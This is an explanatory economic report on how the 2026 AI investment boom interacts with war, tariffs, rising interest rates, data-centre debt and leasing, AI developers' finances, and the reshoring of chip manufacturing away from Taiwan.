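Using past conflicts, the IMF estimated in April that one year after a large rise in geopolitical risk, the affected country's output is about 0.8% lower and its currency about 1.8% weaker. The output estimate is a standard for judging 2026. The index behind it draws on ten major newspapers in the United States, Britain and Canada.

Economists often estimate such delayed effects with local projections. They fit a separate equation for each period after the event:

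change in output after *h* years = constant + effect at *h* × rise in risk + other influences

*Quantifying the macroeconomic impact of geopolitical risk* (2024), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, applies this method to GDP growth and inflation. It uses quantile regression to estimate both the average effect and the effect in unusually bad cases. The distinction matters because a threatening speech and a closed shipping route can both raise a newspaper index but have very different economic effects.

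An output loss of 0.8% is more than twice the 0.3 percentage points that the IMF thought faster gains from AI might add to near-term world growth. The currency's fall matters less for AI users because it raises the price of a service charged in dollars by less than 2%.

The average may be too low for countries that depend on Gulf oil, since the IMF found in October that price rises caused by physical shortages do more lasting damage than those caused by fear of a conflict. The average may be too high for countries that export AI hardware. South Korea's won, for example, was stronger in December than a year earlier despite the war. One war is too little evidence to tell whether AI exports generally protect a country, because something else about South Korea and Taiwan in 2026 could explain the result.

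### Whether AI offset the shocks

World growth of 3.1% despite tariffs and a closed strait gives some support to the view that AI will outweigh economic and political obstacles. The argument is convincing for South Korea and Taiwan but weaker for the world as a whole, because most of the protection came from the energy market and tariffs were falling at the same time.

A world average also offsets losses in some countries with gains in others, even though those gains do not compensate the countries that lost. Higher chip exports from Taiwan do not help people in an African country that imports oil pay for fuel. In October, the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies, even as it raised its forecast for the world as a whole. In many of these economies, people have faced higher prices because of the war and received little income from the AI boom.

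South Korea and Taiwan would have profited from the AI boom even without the war, because they had built their chip industries over decades. The war mainly determined which countries lost, and some of those might otherwise have invested more in AI. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has to pay for any AI plans out of a shrinking economy.

The tariffs and the war also left the AI boom's main inputs largely intact. American companies could still import servers, raise money and buy electricity in the United States, which produces more energy than it uses. The two years therefore show that AI investment can continue through a serious shock to other parts of the economy, but they are poor evidence of what would happen if a conflict stopped chip exports from Taiwan.

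### Productivity from using AI

Almost all these figures measure the effects of building AI or selling its hardware. A country can benefit from AI exports even if its own firms hardly use AI. The World Bank, for example, raised its growth forecast for Thailand because of AI-related exports but warned that weak use of AI at home could limit the benefits, according to Thailand Business News' *World Bank raises Thailand’s 2026 growth outlook to 2%* (2026). Hou reports that the IMF treats AI as a boost to demand for now, and that AI has yet to boost supply by raising productivity.

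The United States is the most likely place to find such gains. In April the IMF described the US economy as having strong output but low employment growth, which implies rising output per hour. If GDP grows by 2.3% and hours worked by 0.3%, labour productivity grows by about 2%, which would be 0.4 percentage points faster than the average since 2007.

AI is only one possible cause of the improvement in productivity. The improvement began in 2023, when few firms had much experience with generative AI, so it probably started for other reasons. The Soft Machines blog post *The economic impact of AI* attributes part of it to higher oil and gas production and part to the technology sector itself. Oil and gas companies employ few workers relative to their output. If an industry that makes up 2% of GDP grows by 10% without hiring, that alone raises national productivity by 0.2%.

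The post also notes strong productivity growth in services that use technology, and says it is plausible that AI explains some of it. This is the most relevant evidence of productivity gains from using AI, but firms in these services also buy ordinary software and reorganise their work for other reasons.

Tariffs and war can make the productivity figures misleading too. Firms that are unsure about next year's costs may put off hiring and ask their existing staff to do more. Output per hour then rises for a while without any new technology. Firms that replace departing staff with AI produce the same pattern in national statistics. Comparing industries would help separate the two causes, since caution should slow hiring in most of them, while AI should raise productivity more where people use it more.

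AI's possible share can be estimated from how quickly its use spreads:

yearly gain in productivity = increase in the share of hours worked with AI × gain in output during those hours

If the share of work hours in which people use AI rises by 5 percentage points in a year, and AI makes people 2% more productive during those hours, national productivity rises by 0.1%. That is a quarter of the 0.4-point improvement. If the share rises by 10 points and the productivity gain is 4%, AI accounts for the whole improvement. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, so AI could explain anything from a small part of the recent improvement to all of it.

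Even the higher estimate covers only the first years of use. If the share of working hours in which people use AI kept rising by 10 points a year, it would reach 100% within a decade, and further growth would have to come from larger gains per hour. If the gain stayed at 4% for each hour of use, output per hour would rise by 4% once, about as much as it usually rises in the American economy in two and a half years. Forecasts of much faster growth therefore depend on AI that does far more than save its users a few minutes an hour.

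## What financial markets show about paying for the AI build-out

AI investment continued through the tariffs and the war partly because technology companies could still raise money. Borrowing became more expensive during 2026, just as companies that used to pay for data centres out of their profits began to borrow heavily. If costly credit limits AI, the effect should show up in these companies' spending plans or in the terms on which investors lend to them.

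### From profits to borrowed money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, although some of that, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI.

Demand is strong, but cloud companies no longer bring in enough cash to pay for the AI build-out. According to TMTPost's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), they had sold all their capacity by October and had orders running into 2028. Yet their free cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on equipment and buildings, was negative for the first time in years.

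Borrowing makes up the difference. The Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability put new debt for "advanced computing" at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Such debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

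The Bank of England's estimate looks much smaller. The Bank expects hyperscalers to sell just over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two estimates probably differ because the Fed includes other kinds of borrowers and debt, and leaves banks out of the total. By the Bank of England's count, hyperscalers, chip makers and data centre operators together borrow more than the British government does.

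The need for outside money will probably grow. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects almost $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, and expects about half of it to come from outside financing. A company that builds from its profits can stop at any time, but one that has borrowed still owes interest after it stops. If customers do not come, its lenders may lose money as well as its shareholders.

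### Leases, guarantees and circular deals

Much of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt in the technology companies' accounts. Typically, a developer sets up a separate company to build a data centre, which a technology company agrees to lease for many years. Lenders finance the separate company because they trust the technology company to pay the rent. The technology company's balance sheet hardly changes until the lease starts.

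The Fed examined Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. They had also committed more than $2 trillion through guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. Their ordinary debt was much smaller, at just over $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

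The Fed warns against comparing the $3 trillion directly with debt, because the figure is a sum of payments due over many years. If the companies paid it in equal parts over 15 years, it would be worth about $2.1 trillion today at an interest rate of 5%. Some of the guarantees may also never cost the companies anything. Even so, a company that signs a lease cannot postpone the rent as it could have postponed an investment.

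Chip makers also help their customers pay for chips. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026) summarises the Fed's account of how this works. A smaller AI company borrows money to buy chips and offers them as security. The chip maker reassures the lender by guaranteeing the chips' future value, and often buys shares in the AI company as well.

Such deals are called circular because some of the chip maker's money returns to it as revenue. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The deal can still turn out well if the AI company finds enough customers. But if demand for AI falls, the chip maker loses sales, its shares in the customer lose value, and lenders call on its guarantees. If it has guaranteed a price of $40 for a used chip that now sells for $20, it must pay the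 other $20 while it is selling fewer new chips.

### Interest rates in late 2026

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on 16 September 2026, although President Donald Trump had wanted lower rates. It was the first increase since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). By 1 December, investors were almost certain the Fed would raise the rate again at its meeting on 8–9 December, and expected increases totalling 0.75 percentage points by June. These figures and most of those in the table come from Liezel Once's *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (2026).

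| Interest rate | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's target | 3.75–4% | since 16 September |
| Two-year US government bonds | 4.84% | 1 December |
| Ten-year US government bonds | 5.05% | 1 December |
| Thirty-year US government bonds | 5.42% | 1 December |
| Average thirty-year mortgage | 7.11% | week ending 12 November |

The yield on ten-year government bonds, which is the yearly return to someone who buys one now, reached 5.09% on 3 December, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Slightly Weaker But Broadly Sideways*. Prices in the United States rose by 3.8% in the year to October. The Fed's rate minus that inflation was almost zero, so short-term credit was expensive mainly compared with the recent past. Long-term credit, which matters more for data centres and houses, was more clearly expensive. If investors expect inflation to average 2.5% over ten years, the government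 pays about 2.5% a year after inflation, and companies pay more.

### War, deficits or AI borrowing

Economists divide a long-term yield into two parts:

long-term yield = average short-term rate expected over the period + term premium

The term premium is the extra return that investors require to lend for a long time. War raises yields mainly by raising the expected short-term rate, because expensive oil causes inflation and central banks respond by raising rates. Large public deficits can raise the term premium, because investors have to absorb more bonds. AI investment can raise both the expected short-term rate and the term premium, because it adds to inflation and competes with government bonds for savings.

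In early December, the two-year yield was almost a percentage point above the Fed's rate, but the ten-year yield was only 0.2 points above the two-year. Expected rate increases therefore seem to explain more of the high yields than the term premium does. The same yields would imply a larger term premium if investors expected the Fed to cut rates again within a few years.

The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion about Britain in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). British yields rose mainly because investors expected higher policy rates. Those expectations reflected energy prices and resilient growth. In France, worries about public finances and politics mattered more. The war may also affect the term premium directly. In May, the Fed attributed a rise in the American premium partly to tensions in the Middle East, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability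 Report* (2026).

In August, some American bond yields reached levels last seen in 2007, and AI companies received much of the blame. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, suggested that the companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Sebastian Mallaby was sceptical of blaming AI companies. He put the government's own deficit first among the causes, because investors hold almost $32 trillion of US government bonds and the government borrows nearly $2 trillion more each year.

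The Bank of England says AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates worldwide, but doesn't estimate by how much. A rule of thumb for public debt is that extra debt worth 1% of GDP raises long-term rates by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. If AI debt has the same effect, $680 billion of it, about 2% of American GDP, would add 0.04 to 0.06 points. The government's deficit adds about three times as much. Neither comes close to explaining a yield of 5%, though both effects build up if the borrowing continues for years.

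This estimate leaves out the effect of AI spending on inflation. That effect may have raised yields more than the extra bonds did, by making rate increases more likely.

Bessent's suggestion makes some sense for the AI companies too. A chip that loses a quarter of its value each year has lost more than three-quarters after five years, so a thirty-year bond is a poor way to pay for it. But companies that borrow for five years have to find new lenders sooner, possibly during a crisis.

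### Whether dearer money has slowed AI

The four largest spenders have hardly changed their plans since yields rose. Fitzgerald compares their forecasts of capital spending for 2026 at three dates.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
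| Microsoft | about $140bn or more | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The companies added about $80 billion or more to their spending plans between January and July, despite the war and rising inflation. The top of their combined range fell by only $5 billion between July and October, even though yields reached their highs in August and the Fed raised its rate. Microsoft accounts for the whole fall, which it blamed on other companies' late delivery of data centre capacity.

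Expensive credit could have contributed to the delay, because the companies that build data centres for Microsoft depend more on borrowed money than Microsoft does. But shortages of power equipment or skilled workers could also have caused it, and Microsoft's explanation gives no evidence that financing was a cause.

For the technology companies themselves, interest is a minor cost. If the seven companies that the Fed examined had to pay one percentage point more on all $800 billion of their debt, they would owe an extra $8 billion a year, about 1% of what just four of them plan to spend on capital investments in 2026. The immediate increase would be smaller, because existing bonds keep their rates until they fall due.

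The 2026 plans are a weak test, however, because companies order chips and sign building contracts long in advance and could not have cut much by October even if they had wanted to. Their plans leave about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third, after a 22% rise from the second quarter to the third. This could be an early sign of slower growth, or the companies may be forecasting cautiously. Spending in 2027 will be more informative, and the Bank of England expects the industry to need even more financing then.

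### Falling share prices

AI shares have fallen sharply several times without stopping the build-out. After the worldwide fall in July, the four companies left their October plans almost unchanged. In the third week of November, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned days earlier, led the swings in AI shares.

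If shareholders spend 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose, a permanent loss of $4 trillion would reduce their annual spending by $120 billion, or almost 0.4% of American GDP if they all lived in the United States. Prices recovered somewhat within days, so the actual effect was probably much smaller.

Share prices and bond yields moved together in early December. Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026) reports that yields dropped on 4 December after weak job growth, while technology shares fell to their lowest level of the week. Investors expect the Fed to raise rates more when AI shares rise and less when they fall, so high yields partly reflect confidence in AI.

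This link gives AI companies some protection, because a slump in their shares should make government bond yields fall. But lenders may demand a larger premium from AI companies just as government yields drop, and the Fed may not be able to cut rates if the war keeps inflation high.

### Where high rates are hurting first

Home buyers pay more to borrow than they did a year ago. A $400,000 thirty-year mortgage costs about $2,690 a month at 7.11%, compared with about $2,460 at 6.25%, roughly the rate in late 2025. According to Fan, the Fed found that house prices were growing slowly but were still high relative to rents. Owners of commercial property also face risk when they have to refinance. Borrowers were late on car loans far more often than in a typical year.

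Slow growth in house prices is consistent with the prediction that expensive credit reduces investment in buildings before it reduces purchases of chips, and with Furman's finding that investment outside data centres has fallen as a share of GDP. But several years of high interest rates would be expected to slow house prices even without AI, so these figures cannot show how much of the weakness AI borrowing has caused.

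Credit markets show a similar divide between strong and weak companies. Since the spring, the extra interest that companies pay has changed little for investment-grade borrowers and risen slightly for riskier ones. Microsoft and Alphabet are in the safer group, but some of the developers that build for them and many of the start-ups that rent their computers are in the riskier one.

Households and firms as a whole are still in reasonable condition. Household debt has kept falling relative to GDP, and most American homeowners owe much less than their homes are worth. High rates have therefore put pressure on some parts of the economy but have not yet caused a general credit crisis.

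### Why central banks are worried

The Fed is most concerned that nobody knows exactly who would lose money if AI revenue disappointed. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders own the riskier parts of the data centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. The Fed's Michael Barr warned that this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs", because investors who can't tell which funds have lost money may sell all of them.

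The Fed also asked 23 people at banks, investment funds and advisory firms about the main risks to the financial system. Twenty of them, or 87%, named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Because they had several dangers in mind, including AI-driven cyberattacks, high share prices and complicated loans, their answers don't show how likely they think a crash is.

The Bank of England worries most about several problems occurring at once. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system, describes how losses on AI shares could spread through hedge funds, many of which invest with borrowed money. If their AI shares fall, these funds have to sell other assets to repay their lenders, possibly including government bonds. Selling those bonds would push up yields during a slump, when they normally fall, and governments with large debts would be less able to help. This is plausible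 because hedge funds are borrowing heavily. The Fed found that their leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013.

This mechanism operated on a small scale in November, when some hedge funds cut their borrowing and made the market swings larger, but the effects on other markets were limited. A fall that lasted for months would be a harder test. In the IMF's scenario of an AI slump, such financial effects cause at least three-quarters of the lost output.

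Europe is also exposed, although it builds less AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. US technology companies now sell more of their bonds in euros, so European investors could lose money on American data centres. Like the IMF, the ECB thinks that optimism about AI has softened the energy shock.

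### The comparison with the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, investors paid very high prices for internet companies, and telecommunications companies borrowed to lay far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The Nasdaq index fell by almost 80% between March 2000 and October 2002. The Fed expects data-centre investment to soon outpace that telecommunications boom.

Shares are expensive again, but by some measures less so than in 2000. The ratio of share prices to expected profits has fallen over the past year because analysts expect higher profits, but it remains above its long-run median. The Fed also looks at how much more return shares offer than safe bonds. If shares cost 22 times next year's expected profits, those profits equal about 4.5% of the price. If safe bonds yield 2.5% after inflation, shares offer about 2 percentage points more to compensate for their risk. In early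 2000, shares cost more relative to profits and inflation-linked government bonds yielded about 4% after inflation, so shares offered little or no extra return.

The companies building the most are also much richer than the telecommunications firms were. Their cash flow let them invest at a similar pace with less debt, though the Fed adds that this was true only until 2026. The circular deals also have a precedent in equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment and lost heavily when those customers went bankrupt.

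AI investors have more to fear in one respect, because chips that sit idle for five years will be almost worthless. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, so other companies could buy it cheaply after the crash and use it for years. But much of the fibre had no users when companies laid it, while customers are already waiting for AI computing power.

### The case that the fears are overblown

Optimists can point first to demand for AI. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes strong growth in cloud revenue in the third quarter. The Fed found that the extra interest companies pay above the government's rate was still below its long-run median, and that total business debt had fallen relative to GDP. If lenders stopped buying their bonds altogether, which is unlikely, the strongest companies could cut their building plans and rely on income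 from their existing business.

João Gomes, a finance professor, thinks raising interest rates to control the boom would be a greater mistake. In *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026) recalls that Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, largely resisted calls to raise rates in the mid-1990s because productivity might be growing faster than economists believed. Unemployment fell and inflation stayed low. Gomes argues that if the Fed drives AI investment abroad, the power plants, skills and businesses around it may never return, and the lost productivity will not appear in any statistic.

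Economic research supports part of this argument. In a 2018 paper cited by Gomes, Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto found that monetary policy affects how much firms spend on developing and adopting technology, and therefore later productivity. But Greenspan faced low inflation, while Warsh faces inflation of 3.8% during an energy shock. Greenspan also raised rates from 4.75% to 6.5% in 1999 and 2000, shortly before the crash. So far the Fed has not deterred much AI investment, since the largest companies have kept to their plans.

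Gomes is concerned about the financing itself. The essay calls for much better data on who has lent to whom, which the Fed began to publish three months later. One can therefore believe that AI will be very valuable and that higher rates are the wrong response, while also believing that some lenders are taking foolish risks.

### How near AI is to paying for itself

The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, show most clearly what customers pay for AI itself. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that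 investors can convert into shares.

OpenAI is further from breaking even than Anthropic. It took in $10 billion in the quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent about $1.03.

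Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. The earlier illustration assumed $800 billion of AI equipment, a little more than the four largest spenders plan to invest this year, and needed $440 billion of revenue a year to break even. The two companies alone bring in about a quarter of that. The true share is higher, because Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, and Meta uses it to sell advertising. But the stock of equipment is also growing, which raises the revenue needed.

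The rest depends on how fast revenue grows. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by 47% each quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, it would pass $440 billion a year within twelve months. At 10% a quarter it would take almost four years, by which time today's chips would have lost about two-thirds of their value. Recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The Wall Street Journal estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion from September to November, but OpenAI disputes this and describes its growth as rapid.

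Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. Spread over ten years, the spending would come to about $90 billion a year. The plan is reasonable if revenue keeps growing even moderately fast, but it would ruin the company if growth stopped.

AI developers are more sensitive to a bad economy than the companies that build their data centres. At its present rate of loss, OpenAI needs almost $44 billion a year from investors, who can refuse to provide it long before Microsoft or Alphabet has trouble selling bonds. Developers probably account for much of the cloud companies' large backlog of orders. If they could not pay for those orders, the cloud companies would lose the revenue and still owe rent on the data centres.

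## Moving chip production: costs, delays and exposure to Taiwan

A company that can pay for a data centre still needs chips, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Governments are therefore paying companies to build chip factories, known as fabs, in safer places. This makes chips more expensive, but it could keep AI development going if a war or blockade cut Taiwan off.

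### From design to data centre

American companies such as Nvidia use specialised software to design AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other companies, then prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one component in a step called advanced packaging, and other firms build these components into servers.

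Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these stages with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

index = 10,000 × sum of the squared market shares

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and one with two equal suppliers scores 5,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

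| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

The figure for Taiwan's share of fabrication comes from a 2021 publication, and the share has probably fallen since TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona. The other figures are more recent.

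The index does not measure which monopoly would be most dangerous in a war. ASML's monopoly is the most complete, but if deliveries stopped, fabs could keep using the machines they already own for some time. A blockade of Taiwan would interrupt fabrication and packaging at once. South Korean companies could keep making memory, but they would have few processors to attach it to.

Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing an input altogether, because a higher price often matters little:

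percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling the input's price raises the chip's cost by only 1%, but nobody can make the chip without the input.

### Reshoring as insurance

The case for reshoring resembles the case for insurance. A country accepts higher costs every year to reduce a very large loss that will probably never happen. The expected yearly benefit is

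yearly probability of the disaster × loss × share of the loss that domestic production prevents

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world GDP, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. American GDP would fall by 6.7% in the war and by 3.3% in the blockade. With American GDP at roughly $32 trillion, the losses would be about $2.1 trillion and $1.1 trillion, respectively.

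If American fabs make chips worth $50 billion a year at Taiwanese prices, and making them in the United States costs 20% more, then insuring against a disruption to Taiwanese supply costs $10 billion a year. The table shows the yearly probability of a disruption at which this insurance breaks even.

| Share of the American loss that reshoring prevents | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 19% |
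| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 25% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |

If the chance of war is 5% a year, reshoring is worthwhile even if it prevents only a tenth of the loss, but if the chance is 1%, it has to prevent almost half. Reshoring is unlikely to do so, because much of the estimated loss comes from disrupted trade with China and falling financial markets, which American fabs would do little to prevent. Nobody can calculate the probability of war from past data, so people who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether reshoring is worthwhile.

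This calculation leaves out some benefits of reshoring. American fabs would also help after a major earthquake in Taiwan, and people may be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

But reshoring could make a war more likely. Some Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives other countries a strong reason to protect Taiwan. If reshoring weakened that reason and raised the yearly chance of war by half a percentage point, the expected American loss would rise by about $11 billion a year, more than the cost of the insurance.

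Stockpiling chips is an alternative to moving production, but chips lose value too quickly for it to work well. If they lose 25% of their value a year and investors require an 8% return, $10 billion a year would cover the cost of holding about $30 billion of chips. The four largest technology companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If 60% of that goes on chips, the stockpile would cover less than four weeks of their purchases.

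### What TSMC has built in Arizona

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for American chip factories and gave companies a tax credit for building them. TSMC received an award of $6.6 billion, according to Manufacturing Dive. That was about a tenth of the $65 billion it originally planned to spend in Arizona.

The plan has since grown to $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the US standards agency, NIST (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the latest $100 billion will probably pay for four more fabs, which will make some of the most advanced chips. *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that President Trump put the total at $365 billion in December, but TSMC said the total had not changed.

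Most of this is still planned. The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (July 2026). The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

| Facility | Technology | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | in operation | since late 2024 |
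| Second fab | 3 nm | building finished in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 | second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and newer | equipment due from September 2027 | by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and newer | site preparation under way by July 2026 | no date |
| Fifth fab | more advanced than the fourth fab | construction began on 4 December 2026 | no date |
| Packaging plant | advanced packaging | early construction in 2026 | no date |

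GeekRadar reports that the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and that AMD has tested server processors made there. The second fab, which TSMC originally planned to open in 2026, has been delayed. By the time it opens, Taiwan will have been making 3-nanometre chips for almost five years. The delay matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips often use a slightly older manufacturing process.

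Packaging is a bigger problem for AI. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) reports that TSMC flies the Arizona wafers to Taiwan to cut, test and package the chips. Local opposition also forced Amkor, which packages chips for TSMC, to move its planned Arizona plant to another site (Awesome Capital, 2026). If China blockaded Taiwan now, Arizona could still make processors, but other packaging companies could replace only a small part of TSMC's capacity. Reshoring would therefore still prevent almost none of AI's losses.

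### What a wafer costs in Arizona

Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in America than in Taiwan range from under 10% to 140%. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the difference below 10%, because modern fabs are so automated that high American wages matter little. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* collects other estimates, including 5–20% from AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and up to 30% from the bank Macquarie. The highest estimate is that an American wafer costs $16,123, compared with $6,681 for a similar Taiwanese one.

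According to TrendForce, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that constructing a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. This is compatible with the low estimates because machines account for most of a fab's cost, and they cost about the same everywhere. They also wear out or become outdated much sooner than the building.

Suppose a Taiwanese fab spends $20 on a building that lasts 20 years for every $80 it spends on machines that last five. Depreciation is then $17 a year, $1 for the building and $16 for the machines. If the building costs four and a half times as much in Arizona and the machines cost the same, yearly depreciation rises by 21%, to $20.50. If depreciation makes up half the cost of a wafer in Taiwan, the more expensive building raises that cost by about 10%.

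The highest estimate could describe a new fab that makes few wafers. In Wccftech's example, each wafer from a fab with a quarter of the output would be two and a half times as expensive, just because the cost of equipment is spread over fewer wafers. A large, busy American fab should come much closer to Taiwanese costs, so 10–30% is a more reasonable long-run range.

TSMC's earlier American plant, WaferTech, took four years to run normally, and its profit margins stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis. Arizona has done better, earning TSMC about NT$31.5 billion ($1 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to figures reported by TrendForce. Borecraft attributes the profit to higher prices, which suggests that customers are willing to pay extra for American-made chips.

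TSMC still expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2–3 percentage points at first and by 3–4 points later. If the margin would otherwise be 60%, a three-point drop means average production costs rise by 7.5%.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The United States has also used tariffs to encourage companies to build fabs. In January 2026 it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips but exempted chips for American data centres. The exemption protected the AI build-out, but it meant the tariff gave AI companies little reason to buy American-made chips.

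An agreement with Taiwan in the same month linked any wider chip tariffs to investment. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, according to NIST, with another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain. Under the terms announced in January, a Taiwanese company building an American fab could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the fab was finished, the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

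Such an allowance can be worth more than the extra cost of production. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and would face a 25% tariff. Each wafer of American capacity lets the company import one and a half wafers tariff-free, which saves $7,500. Even if American production costs 30% more, the extra cost is $6,000. But a company that used its full allowance would still supply 60% of its American sales from Taiwan, so the agreement would reduce American dependence on Taiwan without ending it.

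### Europe, Japan and South Korea

Europe's progress has been slower. Intel abandoned its planned factory in Magdeburg in July 2025. TSMC and its European partners are building one in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make older kinds of chips, mainly for cars and industry. The European Union wants a 20% share of the world chip industry by 2030. In April 2025, its Court of Auditors called this very unlikely and cited a forecast of 11.7%.

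Japan has subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, which began making older types of chip in late 2024. It is also funding Rapidus, a new Japanese company that aims to produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Rapidus would add a new supplier of advanced chips, but the project is riskier than the TSMC factory because the company has never made chips in large volumes.

South Korea already makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and mainly wants to keep that production at home. SK Hynix plans a memory packaging plant in Indiana, due to open in 2028. Even if all these projects succeed, none will soon replace Taiwan's combination of leading-edge fabs and advanced packaging.

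### What subsidies can and cannot change

The IMF's October 2025 outlook includes a chapter by Aiyar, Balima and colleagues (2025) on when industrial policy works. They first modelled a country that starts with production costs 30% above the leader's. Companies learn by producing, so costs fall by 19% each time total past output doubles:

cost = starting cost × 0.81 ^ number of doublings

With a 12% subsidy and a 10% tariff, domestic production grows more than tenfold over 20 years. Consumers pay higher prices for much of that time, because the tariff makes imports more expensive and domestic producers need years to catch up. If domestic firms learn only half as fast, production does not take off and their costs remain 80% above the leader's. Without access to export markets, production grows only about a third as much.

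Under this formula, the speed of learning strongly affects how much a firm must produce to catch up. If the leader's costs stayed fixed, a firm with costs 30% higher could match them by raising its cumulative output to about 2.4 times its starting level. At half the learning rate, it would need about six times. Catching up is harder in practice because the leader keeps improving too.

Under this model, Arizona has better prospects than Rapidus because TSMC can bring its own engineers and methods from Taiwan and already has Apple and AMD as customers. Aiyar and colleagues also find that a country can catch up with or even overtake the leader if foreign investment lets it start with costs closer to the leader's.

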